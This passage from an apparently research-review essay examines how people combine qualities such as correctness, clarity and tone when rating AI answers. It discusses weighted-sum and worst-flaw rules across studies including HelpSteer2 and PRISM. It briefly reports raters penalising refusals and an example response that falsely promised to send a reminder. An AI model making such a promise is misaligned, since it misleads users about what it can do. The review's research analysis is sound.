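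Those figures almost certainly describe averages, not individual ratings. Italian descriptions with one star had anywhere from 1 to 12 errors, and those with two stars had from none to 9. No straight line could explain 96% of the variation in points this scattered. But a few averages nearly always lie close to a line if they move in one direction. A line through the median number of errors at each star level explains 88% of the variation in those medians for Italian and 89% for German. So the study shows that descriptions with more errors got lower ratings on average, but not that the describers took off a fixed amount for each error.

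Other details suggest that they didn't. More than half of the Italian descriptions rated at or near three stars had no errors, and these outnumbered the error-free descriptions with four stars, so something besides the tagged errors must have separated three stars from four. The type of error mattered as well. German descriptions that got an action wrong were rated 1.73 stars lower on average, while those that left out on-screen text were rated only 0.57 stars lower. These differences don't isolate the effect of one error, since a description with one error often has others. Each language also had only one describer, so the results could reflect those two people's habits.

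*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) comes closest to testing the worst-flaw rule, using images. It reports three experiments with 33 participants each. Participants watched sequences of ten images in which a simulated AI system highlighted people near railway tracks and sometimes missed one. Each participant rated the AI's performance on each image and then on the whole sequence, both from 0 to 100.

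When the AI made no mistakes, participants' ratings of the individual images agreed with their ratings of the whole sequence. When it missed people who were easy to see, participants gave the images 69.0 on average but the whole sequence only 53.9. For people who were hard to see, the figures were 74.5 and 66.2. An average that gives extra weight to the bad images can produce that gap, but a plain average can't. The sequence may also have flaws that no single image shows. For example, many participants complained that the AI lost a person it had already found.

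The number of bad images mattered only up to a point. In the first experiment, sequences with a miss in two images scored 68.9, compared with 55.5 for three and 57.8 for all ten. Every sequence had ten images, so number and density rose together. If ratings followed either one, ten misses should have scored much lower than three. If ratings followed only the worst image, sequences with two misses should have scored about the same as the others. Perhaps participants excused a very brief lapse and otherwise considered only whether the AI had missed someone. But the scenes differed in other ways, and whether the missed person was in the path of the train affected ratings more than anything else. The later experiments found a similar pattern but used the same scenes, so those differences could also have affected their results.

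Müller also combined two kinds of mistake. In the second experiment, highlighting an object as if it were a person lowered the rating by 16.3 points, from 95.1 to 78.8. (Müller's text gives a drop of 21.2 points, which doesn't match the reported averages.) In the third experiment, adding the same mistake to sequences in which the AI had already missed someone lowered the rating by only 6.4 points, from 71.5 to 65.1. If the penalties added up, the rating would have dropped by about 16 points again. Under the worst-flaw rule, it would not have changed, as long as the miss is the worse mistake. The result lies in between, but it compares different groups of participants, and uneven steps on the rating scale could partly explain why the second drop was smaller.

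Wu and Aji's results hint, by contrast, that their experts cared about the number of errors. A rater who judges an answer by its worst error should treat one with three minor errors about the same as one with a single minor error. But the experts rated long answers with one minor error at 1137 and those with several at 1024, which corresponds to preferring the former about 66% of the time. The experts made only 200 comparisons in total, or about 30 for each kind of answer, so chance alone could easily move a rating by 65 points.

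No published study seems to have fitted a worst-error model and an error-sum model to the same people's overall scores. Some evaluators have simply chosen one. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses an AI judge to grade each danger in a medical answer from 0 to 5, takes the highest grade as the overall risk, and reports the number of dangers separately. Its stated reason for not adding the grades is that they only rank severity, so a sum would be meaningless. Taking the highest grade is sensible for advice such as telling a patient to stop taking insulin, but this design choice doesn't show how people judge answers.

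Popov and colleagues have already published the data needed for a direct comparison. Their linguists annotated nearly 4,000 translated segments, which had an average of more than four errors each. The number of errors in meaning had a rank correlation of −0.65 with the accuracy score but only −0.27 with the fluency score. For other errors, such as bad grammar, the correlations were −0.21 with accuracy and −0.61 with fluency. The linguists therefore kept the two attributes fairly separate, which limits the halo effect.

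An analyst could group the segments by their most severe error and check whether the score still falls as milder errors are added. If the score doesn't fall, the linguists were judging by the worst error. If it does, repeating the analysis among segments of similar length would show whether each further error lowers the score as much as the one before.

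## Which qualities decide preferences between AI answers?

Unlike a translation, an AI answer can win a comparison by adding useful content. To find out which qualities matter, researchers usually use policy capturing, and they nearly always fit a weighted sum as the model.

### Factual errors cost surprisingly little

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, an early study of this kind, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten types of error, such as repetition, factual errors and refusals of reasonable requests. Four language models had written most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references. A different group of crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

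Hosking and colleagues predicted the ratings with a Lasso regression, which is a weighted sum fitted with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. They report no measure of fit and no interactions between errors.

The zero weights for the other four types, which include harmful content, mean very little. In the usual form of Lasso, if the errors are unrelated, the penalty lowers the weight of an error that occurs in a share $p$ of texts by

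$$\frac{\alpha}{p(1-p)}$$

With the study's $\alpha$ of 0.01, the penalty reduces the weight of factual errors (6% of texts) by 0.18 points and that of refusals (1.9%) by 0.54. The crowdworkers found harmful content in about 3 of 900 texts, so its weight shrinks by 3 points. Harmful content could therefore lower a text's rating by three points on the 1-to-5 scale and still get a weight of zero. The ranking of refusals above factual errors is safer, because the penalty shrinks the weight of refusals more.

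Raters may also have missed factual errors rather than forgiven them. The people marking errors were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, while the people giving scores only had to imagine how happy they would be with the answer. If an error lowers the score by 2 points when a rater notices it, but only one rater in four does, its estimated weight is 0.5.

A second experiment suggests that many errors did go unnoticed, especially in confident answers. Hosking and colleagues told the models to write in different tones, and checked some of the answers for errors themselves:

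| Tone | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so the rise in their column could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

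Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The causal direction is unclear, because a good answer may sound more assertive. But if a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, then how much an error lowers the score depends on the answer's tone. A weighted sum with one term for tone and one for accuracy can't represent that interaction.

### Checking for errors may change the verdict

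The people who marked errors also gave each text an overall score. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than those of the group without a checklist. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed the people who used it to care about those errors.

Some of this difference would appear without priming, because someone who notices a wrong date both marks it and lowers the score, while the other group's scores are compared with marks made by other people. A fairer comparison would correlate each person's score with marks made by others who had the checklist.

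The checklist hardly changed the average score, which was 3.65 without it and 3.59 with it, but it changed the order of the five sources. The human-written references, which had the most factual errors, fell from third place to last, and the model Falcon 40B lost first place to MPT 30B. The scores were so close that chance could account for both changes. If the effect is real, preference data from people who first fill in a form about correctness will overstate how much correctness matters to people who don't fill one in.

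### The reasons raters give

Annotators for the HelpSteer2 dataset rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and also wrote down why they preferred one response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to check whether each justification discussed any of 24 qualities. The model found at least one quality close to the five that annotators had just rated in 90.1% of justifications, and a stylistic quality, such as being friendly or persuasive, in only 5.9%.

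"Stylistic" has a narrow meaning here, because it leaves out good writing and clear structure, which the researchers counted with the other group:

| Quality discussed | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Informative | 63.7% |
| Well written | 38.0% |
| Relevant | 36.7% |
| Truthful | 16.0% |
| Well structured | 13.5% |
| Engaging | 2.7% |
| Persuasive | 1.0% |
| Authoritative | 0.3% |

Annotators can also discuss a quality that didn't affect their choice. In a sample justification from their guidelines, the annotator notes that both responses are correct, then prefers one for its style and formatting. The count would include correctness there, even though it didn't affect the choice.

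Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers scored higher, yet almost none of HelpSteer2's annotators mention an authoritative tone. Wang and colleagues take the low figures for style as a sign that their guidance worked. They may be right, since they told annotators to search the internet when unsure of a fact. But annotators can't report an influence they don't notice, and a confident tone could sway them by making an answer seem more informative. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could have other people rate the assertiveness of HelpSteer2's responses and test whether those ratings predict the annotators' choices.

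The written reasons didn't help a model predict preferences either. Wang and colleagues trained models to name the better of two responses and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better one is already known. A model trained to write the annotators' reasons scored 88.1%, while one trained only on which response annotators preferred scored 90.0%. This is weak evidence that the reasons were inaccurate, because writing a good explanation may be a harder task.

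The guidelines ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and annotators were instructed to favor the higher-ranked quality in a trade-off. This is close to the lexicographic rule described earlier, but it isn't strict, because major differences in readability and formatting could also make a response "much better". Still, a finding that correctness dominates these preferences would partly reflect the annotators' instructions.

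### What attribute weights can mean

In HelpSteer2, annotators' preferences between two responses have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the responses' helpfulness ratings, so helpfulness explains 81% of the variance in preferences. This mostly shows that the annotators were consistent, because the same people gave both judgments and a helpfulness rating is close to an overall verdict.

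It is tempting to add correctness to the regression and ask how much it counts. Suppose the differences in helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, which is plausible because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. The standardized weights then depend heavily on how strongly correctness correlates with preference:

| Correlation of correctness with preference | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on correctness | Variance explained |
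|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 81% |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 82% |
| 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 84% |

The weight on correctness can range from zero to well over half the weight on helpfulness with little change in the regression's fit. Even if the weight were zero, mistakes could still influence annotators' choices. If a mistake makes an answer less helpful and annotators choose the more helpful answer, the weight on helpfulness includes the mistake's entire effect.

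Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all five attribute ratings, then weighted the ratings to maximize its score on RewardBench, not to describe annotators. They tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best combination scored 92.4%, slightly below the 93.0% of a model that predicted only helpfulness.

Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4, so most responses were coherent and the two in a pair seldom differed much. Coherence may therefore explain very few choices, even if it has a large effect on the rare occasions when it is missing.

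### Letting software find the qualities

A list of attributes written in advance can leave out something that matters. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let software find the qualities in seven preference datasets. For each pair of responses, they represented each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder described each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model put the features into words, such as "uses emojis". A logistic regression estimated how each feature affected the choice among responses of similar length.

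Some qualities had large effects on which response won. Headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a public site where users choose between chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, often because users preferred an unsafe answer. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points.

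The same quality can have opposite effects in different datasets. Definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit, but answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points in PRISM, where people discussed topics such as abortion. Responses about environmental sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, although most of its raters were politically center or left. Movva and colleagues found that the topic was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, so this result is weak evidence of what these raters would prefer if a user asked about sustainability.

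Raters' own explanations partly agreed with these features. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, the rater's explanation matched at least one active feature. Four randomly chosen inactive features matched 33.3% of the time, so chance could explain part of that agreement.

Movva and colleagues measured fit by the *AUC*, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Predictions from their features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same preferences. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (0.587 against 0.789). The gap could come from qualities that the features don't capture, or from raters combining qualities in some way other than a weighted sum.

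Movva and colleagues' results probably don't capture how correctness affects preferences. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, partly because correctness might dominate the choices, so their results can't show whether raters prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one.

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) found that correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the strongest predictors of which step-by-step explanation people preferred. The study used 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 80 from the MT-Bench benchmark, mostly on math and logic. Three language models scored the explanations on 12 attributes, and the researchers scored a sample themselves. A model made of many small decision trees then used the attribute scores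 to predict people's preferences.

Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", so its high rank fits the finding that a confident tone hides errors. But correct explanations usually sound right too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of plausibility and correctness. Other results depended on which model scored the attributes. On the MT-Bench questions, conciseness made an explanation less likely to win under GPT-4o's scores and more likely under Gemini's.

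These two studies' findings on whether correctness or formatting matters more don't really conflict, because one study excluded most of the questions where correctness could decide the choice and the other kept almost only those questions.

### Could these models detect another rule?

A model that uses only the differences between two responses' scores can't represent the worst-flaw rule, under which raters judge each response by its lowest score. Suppose two answers both score 8 on correctness, but one scores 8 on clarity and the other scores 4. A worst-flaw rater prefers the clearer answer. If both correctness scores were 2 and the clarity scores stayed the same, the rater would have no preference, because each answer's lowest score would be 2. The model has to make the same prediction for both pairs, because the answers differ by 0 on correctness and 4 on clarity each time.

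The analysis by Movva and colleagues is limited because its features describe differences between responses. They tested whether the effect of a response's qualities depends on the user's question. Adding terms for this raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, but raised it from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF. This is some evidence that the weight of each quality changes with the question. They don't report testing whether one quality's effect depends on another, or including a separate term for the worst quality.

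The decision trees that Li and colleagues used can represent thresholds and interactions. However, their main results only rank the attributes by *SHAP values*, which divide each prediction among the attributes. This ranking can hide the rule a rater uses to combine them. Take the worst-flaw rater from earlier, and suppose correctness and clarity vary independently and evenly between 0 and 10. The average score is 3.33, and an answer with 10 for correctness and 0 for clarity gets 0. For that answer, SHAP assigns +0.83 to correctness and −4.17 to clarity, even though correctness did nothing to raise the score. Over many answers, the two attributes rank as equally important, just as they would for a rater who averages them.

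Predicting choices accurately doesn't show which rule raters use either. If both answers in a pair vary in this way, a plain sum picks the same answer as a worst-flaw rater 83% of the time. The best reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Community Alignment predicted 68.7% of choices. Using the wrong rule could therefore reduce accuracy less than the noise and missing information in real data do.

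A model can even predict choices without being given a rule for combining qualities. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a few principles that explained 65 human choices, such as preferring the more polite answer. GPT-4o then used those principles to judge new pairs. To check that its judgments followed the principles rather than its existing preferences, the researchers reversed all the human choices. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. But the researchers didn't specify how GPT-4o should resolve conflicts between principles, so the result doesn't show how the original raters resolved them.

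Findeis and colleagues use a language model to record which answer each principle favors. Their method could be adapted to test how raters combine these principles. An analyst could predict the preferred answer from the majority of principles, or from only the most important one that applies, and compare both sets of predictions with the human choices.

More recent work still assumes a weighted sum. Two options may differ in thousands of ways, so many sets of weights fit the same choices. To address this, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model to suggest a short list of qualities, then estimate weights only for those. This improved predictions in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, and letting people correct the inferred reasons could improve them further. So stated reasons can be useful, at least when people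 respond to specific suggestions.

AI answers may be harder to describe with a list of named qualities than dilemmas, films or wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that 15 such qualities captured only about 6% of the variation among AI answers, compared with 14–17% for the other three. Their experiments with people did not include AI answers.

### A direct test

The simplest way to test for a worst-flaw rule is to score each answer separately and add a term for its worst attribute:

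$$r = \sum_k w_k x_k + \lambda \min_k x_k$$

The scores then go into the Bradley-Terry formula. If $\lambda$ is zero, the rule is a plain weighted sum, and if only the $\lambda$ term counts, it is the worst-flaw rule. The attributes need comparable scales, and the dataset needs many uneven answers, such as correct ones that are badly written. HelpSteer2 is poorly suited to this because its responses are nearly all coherent, so the worst attribute would usually be correctness and the extra term would add little information.

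HelpSteer2 could more easily show whether annotators followed the order of priorities in their guidelines. If they followed it strictly, coherence should affect their choice when two responses are equally correct, but not when one is clearly more correct. If they instead used a weighted sum of the qualities, coherence should matter in both cases.

The analyst would have to compare log-odds instead of percentages, because in the Bradley-Terry model an extra point changes the percentage much less when one answer already has a large lead. In percentages, a weighted sum of correctness and coherence would look like a rule that ignores coherence when one answer is much more correct.

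Wang and colleagues' training pairs would also make the test harder, because they exclude the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most and the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. These exclusions make sense for training a reward model, but annotators probably disagree most often when one response is more correct and the other is better written. Those pairs would best show how annotators trade one quality against another.

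## Do raters know their own weights, and do they share them?

Raters don't seem to know very well how much each quality counts in their verdicts, and they don't seem to share the same weights, although some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. If raters knew their weights, researchers could ask for them instead of running regressions. If they also had the same weights, developers could treat most disagreement as noise.

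### What people say matters to them

Psychologists have compared the weights people report with the weights fitted to their judgments since at least Slovic and Lichtenstein's work in 1971. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) summarize this research as showing that people have partial insight into their own weights, and that the insight found depends on how researchers measure it. They then looked for the same insight in people who rate AI answers.

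Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to responses from 21 models. The ratings came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which researchers asked 1,500 crowdworkers how important various qualities of AI responses were to them. The participants then talked to chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, the researchers hid the underlying score of 1 to 100 to avoid anchoring.

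Participants said that helpfulness (89.6 out of 100) and factuality (88.7) mattered most and that reflecting their own values (54.2) mattered least. To see whether their ratings followed these priorities, Chen and colleagues had to measure how factual or helpful each response was. They tried three measures for each of seven attributes. The table shows how many rating points the weight on an attribute gained, on average, for each standard deviation of extra importance that a participant gave it:

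| Measure of the attribute | Gain in weight |
|---|---|
| One text feature | 0.08 |
| A mix of 12 text features, fitted to people's perceptions | 0.42 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

The first figure could easily be due to chance. So people who said they valued factuality favored models that others found factual, but they didn't favor responses with a larger share of numbers and capitalized words, the text feature meant to capture factuality. That feature had almost no association with how factual the raters themselves found a response, so the mismatch is only weak evidence that people don't know what they value.

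The third figure is more informative, though it describes models rather than individual responses. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so the figure doesn't just reflect a preference for models that are good at everything.

Qualities that the survey never asked about mattered at least as much as the text features for the seven attributes. With other features equal, a response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusal language lowered the score by 2.14. These results don't necessarily contradict what people said, because longer responses also seemed more factual to them. Length may have been one of the cues they used to judge factuality, as the lens model would suggest.

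Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this weight. Asking "Do you prefer short answers?" may therefore be more useful than asking whether conciseness or helpfulness matters more.

### Personal weights are real but hard to estimate

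Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two responses a participant would rate higher. A model with the same weights for everyone was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information, a participant's written feedback on other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

Weights seem to differ noticeably between people. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If individual weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal.

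Identifying those people is difficult. A typical participant had six conversations, and the average participant supplied 21 ratings, fewer than two for each of the 12 text features. Dawes's rule of thumb calls for 15 or 20 per feature. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with weights from the other half (0.02). In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that a correlation this low is expected with so few ratings, even if people really do differ. *PRISM-X* followed up with 530 of the participants two years later. Chen and colleagues report that it found only marginal gains from training a model on one person's preferences rather than everyone's.

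Of the 1.11-point gain, 0.76 points came from replacing a weighted sum with decision trees, and the rest came from training on pairs of responses instead of single ratings. So a weighted sum of these features misses something, though it may only be that extra length stops helping beyond a certain point.

### Explaining a choice afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can accurately explain even a particular choice, let alone state their weights in general. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead cited differences in quality that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with plausible theories, which are correct only when the real cause happens to be the plausible one.

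Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people who compare AI responses would notice if their choice was switched. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of responses. After ten of the comparisons, each annotator was shown one response, told they had chosen it, and asked why. In four of those ten, it was the response they had rejected. Annotators pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported.

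One annotator chose a response that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

Most annotators didn't do this, however. Language models sorted the explanations by which response they described:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
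|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the response the annotator had chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response on the page | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Of the specific explanations that didn't mention a swap, 62% still fit the original choice. These annotators may have written from memory without rereading the page. The 91% figure is therefore better evidence of inattention than of a lack of reasons. The 21% is a bigger problem for inferring weights from explanations, because those annotators praised a response for qualities that can't have led them to choose it.

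There is also evidence that people understand their choices fairly well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options that differ in several attributes, such as rental homes, and then report how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with computational models of the choices, allowing for a variety of strategies. They conclude that people often know how they made such choices, and know this better than well-informed observers do. People may have less insight when they rate text, because what makes an answer seem trustworthy is harder to name than the rent or size of a home.

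The PRISM data fit that distinction. When participants said they chose a response for its factuality, they had usually also rated it highly for factuality (a standardized association of 0.55). Their reasons had almost no association with length (0.045) or the other text features. Participants could apparently report their opinion of a response but not what had led them to it. However, they gave their reasons and attribute ratings together after the conversation, so the halo effect could account for some of the association between the two.

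Raters can also sincerely value a quality that decides few of their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in PRISM participants' statements of what they wanted from AI in general and in HelpSteer2 annotators' reasons for particular choices. Words about tone appeared in 25.5% of the general statements but 3.6% of the reasons. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but tone, like coherence in HelpSteer2, may also seldom differ between two responses.

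### Seeing the same qualities and choosing differently

Two raters can disagree because they see different things in the responses or because they see the same things and weigh them differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *JudgeProfile*. They asked which response was better overall, and then which had more of a particular attribute, such as specificity or humor. A rater who enjoys detail and one who finds it tiresome can agree on which response is more specific. What Cao and colleagues call a difference in priorities therefore includes disagreement about whether an attribute is good, as well as about how much it matters.

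Seven people judged 21 pairs of responses that language models had disagreed about. Any two raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall verdicts, where coin flips would give 50%. For example, someone asked what to make with leftover bananas other than banana bread. All seven raters thought that one response offered a broader range of ideas and that the other told a better story. Three preferred the first response, two preferred the second and two didn't choose.

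The sample is very small and not random. Cao and colleagues picked cases whose differences were easy to inspect and asked about only two or three attributes in each. The high agreement may partly reflect how obvious those differences were. The pattern reversed on two further pairs that weren't disputed, where the raters agreed on every verdict but on only 84.7% of attribute comparisons.

The raters may also have disagreed about something they weren't asked about. In another case, a user wanted a reminder in 30 minutes. Response A said it had no concept of response time and offered instructions for setting an alarm, while response B promised to send the reminder. All seven raters found A more open about its limitations and B more direct, but three preferred A and four preferred B. They may have weighted honesty and directness differently, or some may have believed B's promise.

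Inconsistency could also explain much of the disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared the same responses in two sessions and preferred the same one both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). When their first preference was slight, they did so 58.6% of the time. Two people with identical weights who were this inconsistent would agree with each other about as often as each agreed with their own earlier choices. The 58.6% rate is close to the 57.6% agreement that Cao and colleagues found between raters. The tasks differed and both samples were small, but the human results in *JudgeProfile* can't show that people have different weights unless the same raters judge the pairs again.

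Raters can also disagree about which response has more of a given quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. Two readers agreed on the better story 51.9% of the time, and agreement on five attributes was only slightly higher, from 52.1% for narrative complexity to 59.2% for empathy. The readers had to choose even when they saw no difference, and judging which story is more authentic is much more subjective than judging which answer is more specific.

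The researchers also fitted a weighted sum to each reader's choices, and the weights differed between readers. Some readers relied more on engagement and authenticity, while others weighted the attributes more evenly. These weights are rough estimates at best, because each fit used only 60 verdicts to estimate five weights, and the same reader supplied both the attribute judgments and the verdicts.

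### Language models as judges

Cao and colleagues asked 21 language models to judge 50,013 pairs of responses and compare them on 87 attributes. Among the 19 models without a severe bias toward one position on the page, two models that preferred different responses still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons.

That figure counts only comparisons in which each model kept its answer when the responses switched places. Without this filter, the models agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of verdicts, so agreement was no higher on attributes than on verdicts. Agreement was also lower on some important attributes. When two of the 21 models disagreed on the verdict, they agreed only 66.0% of the time about which final answer was more correct and 64.2% about which response was more factually accurate.

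The evidence for different weights is stronger. Cao and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each model's verdicts. Each model's weights were very similar across two halves of the data, but the average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.61. In a simulation where every model had the same true weights, it was 0.94. The differences remained when they used one shared set of attribute judgments for all the models. So these models differ consistently in how they get from attributes to a verdict. Seven people with 23 verdicts each are too few to show whether human raters do too.

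### Different weights or different rules?

Raters' fitted weights can differ consistently because the raters use different rules to combine the parts of a response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites older research that lists different weights and different functions for combining evidence as separate reasons why people with the same evidence disagree. Cao and colleagues also caution that their use of a weighted sum doesn't imply that the models combine attributes that way.

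Suppose two raters care equally about correctness and clarity, but one averages the two scores and the other judges by the lower one. Correctness scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and clarity scores from 5 to 10, because AI assistants rarely write very badly. The two scores are unrelated. A regression gives the averager a weight of 0.5 on each attribute, but gives the worst-flaw rater 0.81 on correctness and 0.25 on clarity. An analyst would conclude that the worst-flaw rater cares about three times as much about correctness, when the weights differ only because correctness is more often the lower of the two scores. This rater's weights were equal in the earlier example, where both attributes varied from 0 to 10.

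Single choices are just as ambiguous. Suppose raters compare an even response, worth 5 on both attributes, with one worth 8 on correctness and 3 on clarity. A rater who averages with equal weights prefers the uneven response (5.5 against 5). One who puts 70% of the weight on clarity prefers the even response, and so does a worst-flaw rater. A second pair, with the uneven scores reversed, separates them:

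| Rater | Correctness 8, clarity 3, or even | Correctness 3, clarity 8, or even |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, equal weights | Uneven | Uneven |
| Averages, 70% on clarity | Even | Uneven |
| Worst flaw | Even | Even |

The even response cannot score higher both times under any single weighted average of these values. If $w$ is the fraction of the weight on correctness, the first uneven response scores $3 + 5w$ and the second scores $8 - 5w$. The first scores below the even response's 5 only if $w$ is less than 0.4, and the second only if $w$ is more than 0.6.

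A rater who adds up the scores for each part could still choose the response with even scores twice if an 8 feels barely better than a 5 to them. To rule this out, researchers could use the parallel-lines test to check whether better clarity helps a correct answer as much as an incorrect one.

Each rater would have to judge the pairs several times. If slight preferences are as inconsistent as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and a rater's errors are independent, each choice matches the rater's real preference about 71% of the time. At that rate, if raters judged each pair only once, about 21% of those who take a weighted average with 70% of the weight on clarity would look like raters who judge by the worst flaw.

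## Does the rule change with how the question is asked?

Raters may also switch rules when the task changes. A developer can ask them to score one answer or choose between two, tell them which quality to put first, and show them a paragraph or a long conversation. There is good evidence that people are less likely to mark down an option for its weaker parts when they see it next to another. The evidence about instructions and order is much more limited, especially for AI answers.

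### A dinner set with broken pieces

Psychologists call judging one option by itself *separate evaluation* and judging several together *joint evaluation*. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people make every judgment in one of these modes or a combination of the two.

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students how much they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken.

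| How students saw the sets | 24 intact pieces | 31 intact and 9 broken pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One set alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets together | $29.70 | $32.03 |

The prices for sets seen alone look like averaging. If every intact piece is worth the same and a broken one is worth nothing, an averager who pays $32.69 for the small set should pay $25.33 for the large one. An adder should pay $42.22. Students who saw both sets paid 8% more for the large one, which is the direction adding predicts but well short of the 29% increase in intact pieces. (Cups without saucers may not be worth much.)

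Hsee explains the reversal differently. According to the *evaluability hypothesis*, people who see only one option rely on whatever is easy to judge without a comparison. Students can easily tell that nine broken pieces of dinnerware are bad, but few know what 31 pieces are worth. Another Hsee experiment supports this explanation. Students would pay $2.26 for 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup, but only $1.66 for 8 ounces in a large cup that wasn't full. Students who saw both would pay $1.56 for the small cup and $1.85 for the large one. Ice cream has no good and bad parts to average, so joint evaluation can reverse a preference even if the combination rule stays the same.

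Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*, repeated these experiments with 403 people. Participants who saw one dinner set again valued the small intact set more, by 0.76 standard deviations. Among those who saw both, the large set's advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations and could easily be zero. The ice cream preference reversed again. A 2025 talk at the psychology conference SIPS, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, treats the weaker side-by-side results as a sign that Hsee's explanation may be wrong. Even so, the broken pieces lowered the price a lot when people saw one set and hardly at all when they saw both.

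*Negative Impact of Lower Rated Journals on Economists' Judgments of Publication Lists* (2017) reports a similar result from a survey of 378 economists, who rated imaginary colleagues from 1 to 10 from their publication lists. Some lists had eight papers in good journals, and others had the same eight plus six in lower-ranked journals.

| Lists and how economists saw them | Eight good papers | The same eight plus six weaker ones |
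|---|---|---|
| Two papers in top journals, list seen alone | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Two papers in top journals, lists side by side | 8.03 | 7.93 |
| No papers in top journals, list seen alone | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| No papers in top journals, lists side by side | 6.53 | 6.94 |

The weaker papers clearly hurt a list when economists saw it alone. When economists saw the lists side by side, the weaker papers made no difference in one case and may have helped slightly in the other (p = 0.08).

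However, the economists seem to have given the weaker papers less weight than the good ones. Those who saw a list of only lower-ranked journals, including the same six, rated it 3.2. If the economists had taken a plain average of the papers, the two longer lists would have scored about 6.0 and 5.4 when seen alone, well below their actual ratings. This weighting is the opposite of negativity bias, but it fits the earlier idea that a brilliant act reveals more about ability than a poor one.

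### Why a comparison might weaken averaging

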